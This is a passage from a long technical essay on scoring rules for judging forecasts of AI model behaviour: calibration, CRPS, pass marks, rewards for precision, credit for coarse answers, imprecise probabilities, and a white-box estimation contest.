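| 100% for every correct label, 0% for every wrong one | 0 | 0.0900 | 0 |

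The forecaster who always says 90% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the inputs apart. Saying 100% for one half of the inputs and 70% for the other is badly calibrated but still scores better, because the forecaster who does this knows which half is harder. Calibration alone is easy to get by sampling. A forecaster who runs the classifier on 100 random inputs and predicts the measured accuracy for every input has an expected reliability penalty of only 0.0009.

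Brier made the same point about weather forecasts. A good match between stated and observed probabilities doesn't show that forecasts are useful, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making predictions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

Knowing about the two halves removes 0.0081 of a possible 0.0900, or 9%. Meteorologists call this kind of percentage a skill score. It is easier to read than the raw number, but Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the reference score in the denominator also depends on the outcomes. For the Brier score, the meteorologist Allan Murphy found that the benefit of misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. An examiner can avoid this problem by reporting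 the difference between the two scores instead of the ratio.

Scores from different tests aren't comparable. A forecaster who knows the accuracy of both halves would score 0.0099 on a test of easy inputs and 0.1539 on a test of hard ones, with the same knowledge of the network. If a regulator compares two developers by their Brier scores on their own models, the one with the more reliable model will usually look like the better forecaster. Comparing each developer with a reference forecaster on the same model, as Chan's control group would allow, reduces this problem.

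### Scoring a predicted average

For a distributional question the truth is a number, such as an accuracy of 81%, and the simplest score is squared error. If the forecaster is unsure of the accuracy *A* and reports *a*, their expected loss is

E[(*a* − *A*)²] = Var(*A*) + (*a* − E[*A*])²,

so they do best by reporting their mean. Absolute error elicits the median instead. The two can be far apart. A forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance that accuracy is 95% and a 30% chance that a flaw has pulled it down to 55% should report 83% under squared error and 95% under absolute error. An examiner who uses absolute error will never hear about the flaw.

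Neither score asks how sure the forecaster is. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, recommends proper scores partly for this reason, because they take account of the stated uncertainty as well as the central prediction. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which goes back to Matheson and Winkler's *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* of 1976. The forecaster submits a whole distribution, in the form of a function *F*(*y*) that gives the probability that the accuracy will be at most *y*. If the measured accuracy is *x*, the loss is

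∫ (*F*(*y*) − 1{*y* ≥ *x*})² d*y*,

where 1{*y* ≥ *x*} is 1 if *y* is at least *x* and 0 otherwise. For each threshold *y*, the forecaster has in effect given a probability that accuracy will be no higher than *y*, and the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for that prediction. The CRPS adds these up over all thresholds. Since honesty is best at each one, it is best for the total.

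The same loss can be written as

E|*X* − *x*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|,

where *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecaster's distribution. The first part is the forecaster's average distance from the truth. The second gives back some of the charge for admitting uncertainty. If the forecaster submits a single number, the second part disappears and the CRPS is just the absolute error, so the examiner can compare forecasters who state their uncertainty with ones who don't.

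Suppose two forecasters both predict 90%, one with a standard deviation of 1 point and the other with 5 points, and both use normal distributions:

| Measured accuracy | Squared error, both forecasters | CRPS, 1-point spread | CRPS, 5-point spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.23 | 1.17 |
| 87% | 9 | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| 81% | 81 | 8.44 | 6.32 |

The confident forecaster wins if the prediction is nearly right and loses if it is 3 or more points off. Stating the right spread also helps on average. If a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of *s*, their expected CRPS is about 0.56*s* when they report that spread and 0.80*s* when they submit only the central number.

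The logarithmic score also works for distributions over numbers, but forecasters can exploit it if they submit a density for a quantity that takes only discrete values. Accuracy on 1,000 inputs, for example, can take only 1,001 values, so forecasters can add tall, extremely narrow spikes at exactly those values and greatly improve their score without knowing anything more. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 contest on predictive uncertainty. The problem disappears if forecasters give a probability for each possible value or if the examiner uses the CRPS. The CRPS also gives credit for probability placed near the actual value, while the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the exact value.

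In a case study by Gneiting and Raftery, improper scoring rules rewarded severe overconfidence. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The five runs disagreed less than they should have, since the typical error of their average was 1.55 times their typical spread. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by various factors and found which factor scored best under each rule. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper rules. It was 0.05 and 0.02 under two improper rules, which reward forecasters for the density or probability they put at or near the observed value. A team that tuned its system to either improper rule would have claimed near certainty about predictions that were typically off by 3.3 millibars.

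### Noise in the test and errors that come together

The examiner may ask about accuracy on night photographs in general but measure it on a sample of 1,000. If the true accuracy is 90%, the measurement has a standard deviation of √(0.09/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. This adds about 0.9 squared points to every forecaster's expected squared error. A perfect forecaster therefore averages 0.9, one who is off by a point averages 1.9, and a sampler with 100 passes averages 9.9.

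The noise doesn't favour any forecaster on average, but it hides how good the best ones are. If scores are converted into an equivalent number of passes, a perfect forecaster would look no better than someone who had sampled 1,000 inputs. The examiner can subtract the noise, because its size is known. The alternative is a bigger test, which needs 90,000 inputs to bring the standard deviation down to 0.1 points.

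If the question is about those particular 1,000 photographs, the network and the photographs determine the answer, so it has no sampling noise. But a forecaster who knows only the network's accuracy on night photographs in general will still typically miss by 0.95 points. The examiner therefore has to say whether the question is about these photographs or night photographs in general. If it is about these photographs, a forecaster who submits a distribution should widen it to include the extra error. An uncertainty of 2 points about the true accuracy becomes about 2.2 points for the measured one.

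All this assumes that the network's mistakes are independent of one another. They often aren't, and this limits what an examiner can learn about averages from instance-level predictions. If a forecaster gives a probability for each input, the average of those probabilities is their expected accuracy, however the mistakes are related. But the probabilities leave open how far the accuracy might be from that average. With *N* inputs, a probability of *p* for each and a correlation of ρ between every pair of outcomes, the variance of the accuracy is

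(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

If an event has a 90% probability on each of 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation of its observed frequency is 0.3 percentage points when the outcomes are independent, and 9.5 points when the correlation ρ between each pair of outcomes is only 0.1.

A fixed network that always gives the same label for the same input has no randomness, so the correlation here describes the forecaster's beliefs. Two forecasters might both give the network a 90% chance of being right on each input. The first thinks the mistakes are scattered at random. The second has found a component that may not work properly on this kind of image, and thinks the accuracy is equally likely to be 80.5% or 99.5%. That belief has a mean of 90%, a standard deviation of 9.5 points and a correlation of about 0.1 between correctness on any two inputs.

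The two forecasters will get identical Brier scores whatever happens, and identical squared errors if the examiner asks for a single estimate of the overall accuracy. Their CRPS losses will differ. If the accuracy turns out to be 80.5% or 99.5%, the first forecaster loses about 9.3 points and the second loses 4.75. At 90%, the first loses less than 0.1 and the second still loses 4.75. An examiner who cares about large, systematic failures should therefore ask for a distribution over the average, even when they already have a probability for every input.

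Shared causes also make a long test much less informative than it looks. If the second forecaster is right about the component, someone who says 90% for all 10,000 inputs will get a Brier score of 0.014 if the component works and 0.166 if it doesn't, so the 10,000 questions effectively become one. Miller's correction for questions that share a passage deals with a mild form of this problem. Murphy's reassurance about skill scores doesn't apply here, because it assumes many independent forecasts. The examiner can learn more from the test by choosing inputs from many classes that are likely to fail for different reasons.

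### Yes-or-no grading, pass marks and lopsided penalties

In Chan's example, the developer is graded on yes-or-no answers. Gneiting and Raftery classify this kind of grading as proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't expect a better score by lying, and knowing more helps only if it moves their probability across 50%. In the running example, someone who knows about the two halves answers "correct" for all 10,000 inputs, because the classifier is more likely right than wrong even on the hard ones. They score 90%, the same as someone who knows only that the classifier is usually right.

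The examiner can keep the yes-or-no format and move the threshold. Suppose the penalty is 1 for answering "correct" when the label is wrong and 1/9 for answering "wrong" when the label is correct. Answering "correct" then has the lower expected penalty only when the probability that the label is correct is above 90%. Someone who always gives the same answer gets an average penalty of 0.10, whichever answer it is, compared with 0.05 for someone who answers "correct" for the easy half and "wrong" for the hard half.

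Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every reasonable proper rule for yes-or-no events is a mixture of threshold bets like this one. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, so it works well for rare behaviours.

Pass marks cause another problem, because a developer who needs to pass wants the best chance of clearing the mark, not the best average score. Suppose passing requires a Brier score of 0.20 or lower over ten yes-or-no questions, and the forecaster knows nothing about any of them. Honest answers of 50% score 0.25 and always fail. If the forecaster instead answers 0% or 100% at random, each wrong answer adds 0.1 to the score, so two or fewer wrong answers are enough to pass, which happens 5.5% of the time. With 100 independent questions, the chance of passing this way falls below one in a billion. Pass marks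 are much safer on long tests, provided that the answers don't depend on a common cause.

A tolerance has a worse effect on predictions of averages. The forecaster in the earlier example thinks there's a 30% chance that a flaw has cut the accuracy from 95% to 55%, so their honest mean is 83%. If the examiner passes any prediction within 2 points of the true accuracy, 83% is certain to fail, while 95% has a 70% chance of passing. This gives developers who suspect a flaw a reason to hide it, even though they are the ones most worth hearing from.

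Even without a pass mark, a proper rule guarantees honesty only if the forecaster wants the highest average score. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that the quadratic rule needs forecasters who are neutral about risk. A "binarized" rule avoids this by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, although a regulator may not want to hand out licences by lottery. Both kinds of rule also assume that the reward is worth the same whatever the outcome. For a developer it probably isn't. If the model turns out to be dangerous and the regulator blocks it, a good prediction score is little comfort. Suppose a developer thinks there's a 20% chance of this and would care half as much about the score in that case. Their best report under the Brier rule is

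0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

Chan considered penalizing developers more for underestimating a model than for overestimating it, but worried that they would exaggerate. We can calculate by how much. Suppose the examiner uses absolute error, but multiplies the penalty by four when the prediction is too low. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the penalty by 4 units per point when the truth is higher and increases it by 1 unit per point when the truth is lower. These effects balance when the truth has a 4/(4 + 1) probability of being below the prediction, so the forecaster should report their 80th percentile.

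A developer who thinks a model will complete about 60% of a set of hacking tasks, with a standard deviation of 5 points, would report about 64%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, they would report about 68%. Someone who is certain would report 60%. The exaggeration is limited by the forecaster's uncertainty, and it does harm only if the examiner reads the number as a best guess instead of an 80th percentile. One of Chan's remedies is to look for developers who repeatedly overestimate. Combined with this penalty, that remedy would wrongly flag honest forecasters, because their predictions would be too high 80% of the time.

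The distortion is larger for probabilities. If the examiner multiplies the Brier loss by four whenever the dangerous behaviour occurs, someone who believes the behaviour has a 20% chance of occurring minimizes their expected loss by reporting 50%.

It seems better to leave the scoring rule alone and apply caution when deciding on a release. The examiner can ask for honest probabilities and refuse a release if the stated chance of serious harm is above, say, 5%. A developer might still understate that chance to stay under the limit, for the same reasons as with a pass mark, but the number at least has a clear meaning. If one range of outcomes matters more than others, the examiner can give its thresholds more weight in the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery show that the weighted score stays proper, so errors in predicting failure rates above 10% could count for more without giving the developer a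 reason to exaggerate.

### Paying for precision

Forecasters get their best expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting what they believe, even if they have done no work to form that belief. Whether further work is worthwhile depends on how much it raises their expected score under the rule.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, use a biased coin to study how scoring rules can encourage precise forecasts. The forecaster must state the probability that tomorrow's flip will be heads, and today can flip the coin as often as they like at a fixed cost per flip. Their motivating example is a weather forecaster who pays for the computation in each run of a simulation, much like a forecaster who pays for forward passes.

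After *n* flips, one more flip raises the expected reward by about

*p*(1 − *p*)*R*″(*p*)/(2*n*²),

where *R* is Savage's curve of expected rewards and *R*″ measures how sharply it bends. For the Brier score *R*″ is 2, so the gain is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*². At *p* = 0.9, another pass is worth about 0.0009 after ten passes and 0.000009 after 100. The reward for precision dries up quickly. A forecaster stops when the next flip costs more than it brings in, and as a result their typical error shrinks only with the fourth root of the cost per flip. To halve the error, the examiner has to make the stakes 16 times as high.

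For the logarithmic score, the curvature cancels the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so another flip improves the expected score by about 1/(2*n*²) whatever the coin's bias. Further work on an event with a probability near 0 or 1 barely improves the Brier score, but it improves the logarithmic score as much as the same work on an event with a probability of 1/2.

To compare whole rules, Neyman and colleagues scale them so that a perfect forecaster earns the same on average and one who never flips earns nothing. They then derive an index that is proportional to the forecaster's typical error when flips cost very little:

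| Scoring rule | Index (lower means smaller errors) |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.253 |
| Logarithmic | 0.260 |
| Quadratic (Brier) | 0.279 |
| Spherical | 0.296 |

The spherical score is another standard proper rule. Switching from the quadratic rule to the best possible one would cut errors by about 9%, as would raising the stakes by a little under 50%. So the choice among the common rules matters less than the size of the stakes. If very large errors are the main worry, the order changes and the quadratic rule does better than the logarithmic one.

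*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) considers a forecaster who chooses only whether to acquire some information, and an examiner who can vary the score for any given outcome by at most 1. The best rule for a single yes-or-no event or a single average is V-shaped, which amounts to a bet on whether the answer is above or below what people expected beforehand. In the running example, this is the bet with the threshold at 90%. Knowing about the two halves improves the expected score by 0.05 under this rule and by 0.0081 under the Brier rule. If a developer's staff needed a week to find out which inputs are hard, the developer would have six times as much reason to have them do so under the V-shaped rule.

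The V-shaped rule requires the examiner to know where to put the threshold. If the threshold were 75%, both halves of the test would be above it and knowing about them would not improve the forecaster's expected score, which is the same fault that yes-or-no grading has with a threshold of 50%. The V-shaped rule also gives no extra reward for telling 95% from 99%. The quadratic rule doesn't require choosing a threshold, and the paper proves that it is a reasonable default. When the best rule would give an incentive of *c*, the quadratic rule always gives at least *c*², and no rule chosen without knowing what the forecaster might learn can guarantee more than 32*c*². An examiner with a good estimate of the base rate might use the V-shaped rule, perhaps with a small amount of Brier score mixed in to make it strictly proper.

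When there are many averages to predict, adding up separate scores can be far from the best way to encourage work. If the questions are symmetric, then under the best rule in the paper, the forecaster chooses one question to be scored on, and will pick the one where they learned something most surprising. A developer who had discovered that a classifier fails on snowy night photographs would choose that class. This works in the paper's model because a single effort provides information about every question. In a real test, though, a developer could study one class thoroughly and ignore the others.

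*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies forecasters who divide their effort among several tasks. It finds that one of two simple rules always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result. The first adds up the separate scores and cuts off the total at the limits of the allowed range. The second gives the maximum score if the forecaster's reports exceed a threshold and zero otherwise. This all-or-nothing rule can make sense when the examiner wants a developer to study every class, since studying half of them may score zero. The examiner still needs a long test with varied questions, or forecasters will do better by gambling than by working.

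## Credit for coarse but calibrated answers

Turner considered a milder version of his test, in which developers predict only the algorithm a model will write for a coding task, not the tokens. He thought this would be far too easy, and sometimes it would be. For example, if a model asked to sort a list calls a built-in function 95% of the time, anyone who has read a few transcripts will know this, and only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty will remain (one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip). But if the model is equally likely to use any of 20 algorithms, a forecaster who can say which one it will use removes 4.3 bits. An examiner can tell these cases apart by scoring a forecaster who knows only how often each algorithm occurs.

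A forecaster who studies a network may well gain only coarse knowledge of it. For example, they might find the part of a classifier that detects dogs without learning how the classifier distinguishes breeds. The examiner should give credit for such knowledge, but not for vague answers given just to avoid being wrong.

### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 labels in 20 groups of 50. Forecaster A is 90% sure of the group but knows nothing more, so A gives each of its 50 labels 1.8% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 950. Forecaster B gives one label 40% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. Both are calibrated, since A's group is right 90% of the time and B's label 40%.

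| | A | B | Someone who knows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected logarithmic loss, in bits | 6.54 | 6.95 | 9.97 |
| Expected Brier loss | 0.984 | 0.840 | 0.999 |
| Exact matches | 1.8% | 40% | 0.1% |

A wins on the logarithmic score and B wins on the Brier score. The logarithmic score gives A a lot of credit for usually narrowing 1,000 labels down to 50. The Brier score depends on squared probabilities, and the square of 1.8% is tiny, so A scores barely better than a forecaster who knows nothing.

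Both scores are strictly proper, so A and B each maximize their expected score by reporting honestly. But proper scores can differ in how much credit they give for coarse knowledge. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the choice among the infinitely many proper scoring rules as a value judgment, and here that choice determines whether A or B scores higher.

### Scoring the group and the label

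The probability of a label is the probability of its group times the probability of the label given the group. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the logarithmic loss splits into two parts:

| Expected loss, in bits | A | B | Someone who knows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.89 | 3.41 | 4.32 |
| Label within the group | 5.64 | 3.54 | 5.64 |

A knows a lot about the group and nothing about the label within it. B knows mostly about one label, and can infer a little about the group from that. The examiner can publish the group and within-group scores separately. If they need a single score, they can weight the two parts differently, and honesty will still be the best strategy because the forecaster can choose the group probabilities and the probabilities within each group independently. A wins if the weight on the group part is at least 84% of the weight on the within-group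 part.

The Brier score doesn't split this way, but the examiner can calculate it once for the labels and once for the groups, then add the results. This gives 1.17 for A and 1.64 for B, so A now wins. The sum is strictly proper because the label score is strictly proper and the group score is proper. A would still win if the group score had only a quarter of the label score's weight.

Adding up losses across levels can reward a forecaster for misreporting probabilities when some labels have more levels above them than others. *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases* (Urbani, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) studies the rule that sums the logarithmic losses for the label and for every group that contains it. Suppose that "beagle" and "poodle" belong to the group "dog" while "cat" stands alone. The rule then counts two losses for a dog and one for a cat. A forecaster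 who thinks a cat and a dog are equally likely does best by reporting a 67% chance of a dog, because mistakes about dogs are penalized more. Urbani and colleagues prove that such a rule is proper only if the weights on the levels add up to the same total for every label. In this example, the examiner can fix the rule by treating "cat" as a group of one and counting its loss twice.

### Why the examiner must fix the groups first

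A forecaster who can choose the groups can look accurate while predicting very little. They could put 999 of the 1,000 labels in one group and be right nearly every time. Even if each group must contain 50 labels, they can group the 50 most common ones. If those account for 60% of the classifier's outputs, the forecaster can be right 60% of the time by always predicting that group, without looking at the input.

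The examiner shouldn't choose the groups after seeing the outputs either, because for any wrong answer there is some grouping that puts it with the right one. This is a danger with text and code. Suppose a forecaster predicts "a method that splits the list into parts", and the model writes quicksort. A sympathetic judge would accept the prediction, but would also have accepted it if the model had written merge sort. The examiner should therefore list the possible algorithms and write the rules for classifying programs before anyone runs the model. Whoever classifies the programs shouldn't see the predictions.

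It is also better to reveal the groups only when the questions arrive, because a developer who knows them months earlier can train a small surrogate that predicts only the group. Using several groupings, such as by animal, by background and by colour, makes this harder.

### Credit for near misses

Some outputs have a natural order. If a forecaster predicts how harmful a reply will be on a five-point scale, the examiner may want to penalize an error of four points more than an error of one. The ranked probability score, which is the CRPS for a discrete scale, does this.

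*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) gives an example in which three forecasters predict which of five ranges, from low to high, a wind farm's output will fall in. All three assign a 60% probability to the middle range, and the output falls there.

| Where the other 40% goes | Brier loss | Ranked probability loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on each of the other four ranges | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 20% on each of the two nearest ranges | 0.24 | 0.08 |
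| 20% on each of the two furthest ranges | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The Brier score is the same for the second and third forecasts. It is better for the first, because the Brier score penalises misplaced probability less when it is spread thinly.

*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) extends this idea to labels that have no single order but are more or less similar, such as a golden retriever, a Labrador and an elephant. It uses the CRPS formula, E|*X* − *x*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|, with the difference between two numbers replaced by a distance between two labels. The distance along the branches of a tree gives a proper score, though not every distance does. In the example with 20 groups, two labels in the same group are two steps apart (up to the group and down again), and labels in different groups are four steps apart. The score then equals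 the sum of the group and label Brier scores, so A again gets 1.17 and B 1.64.

Without its second term, the formula could reward dishonest forecasts. If the loss were only the average distance between the forecast and the actual label, A's expected loss would be 2.35 for an honest forecast and 2.16 for giving 100% to any one label in the likely group. Hilfiker and colleagues show that a common measure for image classifiers, the distance from the top prediction to the true label, is improper too. They also propose a "diffusion score" with an adjustable setting that takes it from the ordinary Brier score for labels to a weighted Brier score for clusters of similar labels.

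*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against the ranked probability score, which rewards near misses, and notes that the logarithmic score is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) reports the statistician Robert Winkler's view that scores of this kind can be better for drawing inferences, while scores that account for distance make sense for many decisions. An examiner deciding whether a model is safe to release has good reason to care whether a forecaster was off by one point or four on a harm scale. But if the forecaster claims to know how a classifier separates beagles from poodles, predicting the wrong breed is a failure.

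### Ranges for an average

A coarse answer about an average is a range, such as "between 84% and 96%". The interval score is the width of the range, plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α times the distance from the true value to the range, where 1 − α is the confidence that the examiner asks for. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so the penalty is 10 for each percentage point between the true value and the range. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best by giving their 10th and 90th percentiles. A range of 0% to 100% always contains the true value, but it scores 100 because of its width.

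The interval score also works better than absolute error or a pass mark for the forecaster who saw a 30% chance that a flaw had cut accuracy from 95% to 55%. An answer of exactly 95% has an expected loss of 0.3 × 400 = 120, while "between 55% and 95%" always loses 40, so the forecaster does much better by revealing the possible flaw.

The examiner can also ask for ranges at several confidence levels and combine the scores, as epidemiologists do with the weighted interval score. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* finds that this score differs from the logarithmic score mainly when the outcome is far from what the forecaster expected. The paper suggests that the harsher logarithmic score may be more appropriate if even one badly wrong forecast would do serious harm.

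### How precise people choose to be

In a psychology study, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) found that people trade accuracy against informativeness when they rank estimates. For one question, they told people that 159 countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, then asked them to compare two estimates of that number, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". About 90% preferred the first, although only the second contained the right number.

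The interval score agrees with them at some confidence levels. For 80% ranges, the narrow estimate's penalty is 10 + 10 × 9 = 100 and the wide one's is 250. For 95% ranges, each unit outside the range adds 40 to the penalty, so the narrow estimate's penalty is 370 and the wide one scores better. The examiner should therefore tell forecasters which confidence level the score assumes.

People often give ranges that don't match the stated confidence level. In Yaniv and Foster (1997), *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, 43 people gave 95% ranges for 42 quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest. Only 43% of the ranges contained the right answer. A typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%. The ranges were no wider than those of another group, who answered as if a friend had asked them in casual conversation. But each person's wider ranges tended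 to have larger errors, with an average correlation of about 0.76. You can therefore tell a good deal about how much a forecaster knows from the width of their ranges, even when their stated confidence is far too high. A post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern argues that narrow guesses needn't be a sign of overconfidence, because people want their guesses to be informative as well as correct.

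In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) had people answer questions at two levels of precision, such as a 3-year and a 10-year range for Boris Becker's last Wimbledon title, then choose which answer to submit. According to Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, people chose the precise answer about 55% of the time. A rule that picks the precise answer when confidence in it is above a threshold matched about 90% of their choices, while a rule that compares the expected payoffs of both answers matched only 76%. People still lowered their threshold when precise answers paid relatively more.

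An examiner who scores precise and coarse answers differently therefore can't assume that forecasters will pick the one with the best expected score. It is safer to ask for probabilities at both levels of precision and calculate the score from those.

Ackerman and Goldsmith also found that people with little knowledge often gave answers they weren't confident in, because a range wide enough to be safe would have sounded ridiculous. When "don't know" was an option, they often chose it instead.

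### Paying for a coarse answer or none

Scoring language models on factual questions raises the same problem of how much credit to give a coarse answer. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) pairs about 12,000 questions with an average of 2.9 correct answers each, ordered from specific to general. For example, Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England can all be correct answers to where someone was born. The most specific answer earns 1 point, and the credit shrinks by a constant factor at each coarser level. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero.

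They also tested a method called DRAG, which samples several answers from a model and then uses a model to find what they have in common. If the samples give three different dates in 1958, DRAG answers "1958". Accepting coarse answers raised accuracy by about 5 points with ordinary answering and by nearly 20 points with DRAG. For obscure people and places, the models could often give a correct general answer even when they got the details wrong. A forecaster could use DRAG in a prediction test by drawing several outputs from a surrogate and reporting the group they all belong to.

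The payments in this scheme are arbitrary. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, base them on how much an answer narrows down the possibilities:

log(possibilities before / possibilities after the answer) / log(possibilities before / possibilities after the most precise answer).

Starting from a range of 1,000 years, the right day earns 1, the right year about 0.54 and the right century about 0.18. A wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining earns 0. In the two-forecaster example, naming the right group narrows 1,000 labels to 50, which earns log 20/log 1,000, or about 0.43. Here is what A and B can expect if they choose their best option:

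| Payment rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right label 1, right group 0.43, wrong answers 0 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Right label 1, right group 0.43, wrong answers −1, abstaining 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

With no penalty for errors, A and B score almost the same. With the penalty, B abstains and scores zero, because a label with a 40% chance of being right isn't worth the risk. B therefore gets no credit for being able to pick the right label out of 1,000 far more often than A can.

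The penalty does discourage empty answers. If there were only two groups of 500 labels, someone who knows nothing could name one at random and be right half the time. Without a penalty, this would earn 0.05 on average, 50 times as much as naming a label at random. Yona and colleagues similarly note that a forecaster could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name. The examiner can check for this by scoring someone who guesses this way.

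Ellinger and Groh's results show that accuracy alone can be misleading. The small model LFM2.5 got 13.8% of dates right. Cutting its answers down to the century raised accuracy to 87.1%, but the average score was only 0.03. They also compared models' answers with generic ones such as "an author", using a rule that prefers a correct answer to abstaining and abstaining to an error. The rule favors the more specific answer only when both are correct. Against every model, the generic answers won more often than they lost. Scoring that puts avoiding errors first will therefore reward vagueness, even with a bonus for detail.

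It's less clear how much coarse answers add when a forecaster can leave out doubtful claims. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, edited GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts. They gave 1 point for a supported claim, 0.6 for a supported but coarser version, 0 for an omitted claim and −1 for an unsupported one. The average score rose from 0.846 to 0.902 when they deleted doubtful claims and to 0.913 when they could also replace claims with coarser ones, so most of the gain came from deletion. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, found a larger advantage for coarser claims. Replacing claims did up to 36% better than removing them on a combined measure of errors and retained information.

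An examiner who uses a proper score can let forecasters abstain for a fixed score. Forecasters then abstain whenever they expect to do worse by answering. The combined rule is still proper, but not strictly, because it no longer distinguishes among the beliefs that lead to abstaining. In the two-forecaster example with logarithmic loss, a penalty of 9.97 bits for abstaining gives nobody a reason to withhold an answer, because a forecaster who knows nothing would lose the same amount by answering. A penalty of 6.7 bits would lead B to abstain, and the examiner would not learn what B knew. Whatever the penalty, the examiner should publish how often each forecaster abstained, since anyone can be accurate by answering only the easiest questions.

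### Forecasters who give a range of probabilities

A forecaster may also give a range for the chance of some behaviour, such as "between 10% and 40%", instead of a single number. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability. The examiner can check a range for an average by measuring the average, but a single event either happens or doesn't, and neither result shows what its probability was.

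Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, looked for a version of the Brier score under which forecasters do best by reporting their true range. One idea is to score whichever end of the range is more favourable to the forecaster. Someone who says "between *p* and *q*" then loses (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. But a forecaster who says "between 0% and 100%" never loses anything. Adding the width of the range to the loss penalises ranges too heavily. A forecaster who says "between 25% and 75%" then loses 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 whatever happens, while one who says 50% loses only 1/4. The first forecaster would therefore do better to report 50%, even if the range is what they believe.

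Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous score that comes out as a single number can be strictly proper for ranges. The reason is easiest to see with a narrow range, such as 49% to 51%. Every forecast has two possible losses, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. Plot these as a point on a graph. As an exact forecast moves from 0% to 100%, its point traces a curve, with one loss falling as the other rises. The point for the narrow range must be close to this curve, and there are only three places it can be:

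- If it is above the curve, some exact forecast has a smaller loss whatever happens, so nobody would report the range.
- If it is below the curve, the range has a smaller loss than some exact forecast whatever happens, so someone who believes that exact probability would report the range instead.
- If it is on the curve, the range ties with an exact forecast, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer the truth.

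They find a solution that uses two scores, one that depends only on the lower end of the range and one that depends only on the upper end. A forecaster who judges each option by its worst expected result, across all the probabilities in their range, does best on each score by reporting that end honestly. But the examiner can't add the scores together, because someone who has no idea about the event would then get a total loss of 2 for honestly saying "between 0% and 100%" and only 1.5 for saying exactly 50%. Instead, the examiner has to rank forecasters on one score and use the other only to break ties, which would be hard to turn into a pass mark or a payment.

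The three published another paper on the result in 2012. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the result slightly and use it to argue that two views held by the philosopher Jim Joyce can't both be right: that rational beliefs are those closest to the truth, and that beliefs can be imprecise. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) still describes the lack of suitable scores as a gap, even when forecasters and decision makers can talk to each other, and sets out to design some.

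An examiner of neural networks can often avoid the problem by changing the question. They can ask how many of 1,000 similar replies will break a rule, rather than the chance that one will, and apply the interval score to the forecaster's range. For a language model's next token, one input is enough, because the examiner can look up the probability the model gives each token. If a forecaster says that the model gives "achieved" a probability between 1% and 9%, the examiner can score that range against the actual figure, as they would a range for accuracy.

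## A contest in predicting averages under a fixed budget

From late May to October 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd ran the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public test of distributional prediction under a compute cap. Each forecaster was a program that received the weights of a random network and had to estimate the average output of every neuron in the last layer within a fixed number of operations. The contest grew out of Wu and colleagues' work on cumulant propagation, which calculates averages layer by layer. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely.

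### The networks and the budget

The networks are the kind Wu and colleagues studied, with random weights, ReLU neurons and standard normal inputs. The averages have no exact formula, so AIcrowd estimates them by running each network on a very large number of random inputs, then grades the programs against those estimates.

The budget is a number of FLOPs. Since a forward pass takes two per weight, we can convert the budgets into passes:

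| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer × layers | 256 × 8 | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| Weights | 0.52 million | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| FLOPs in one forward pass | 1.05 million | 4.19 million | 33.6 million |
| Budget per network in FLOPs | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
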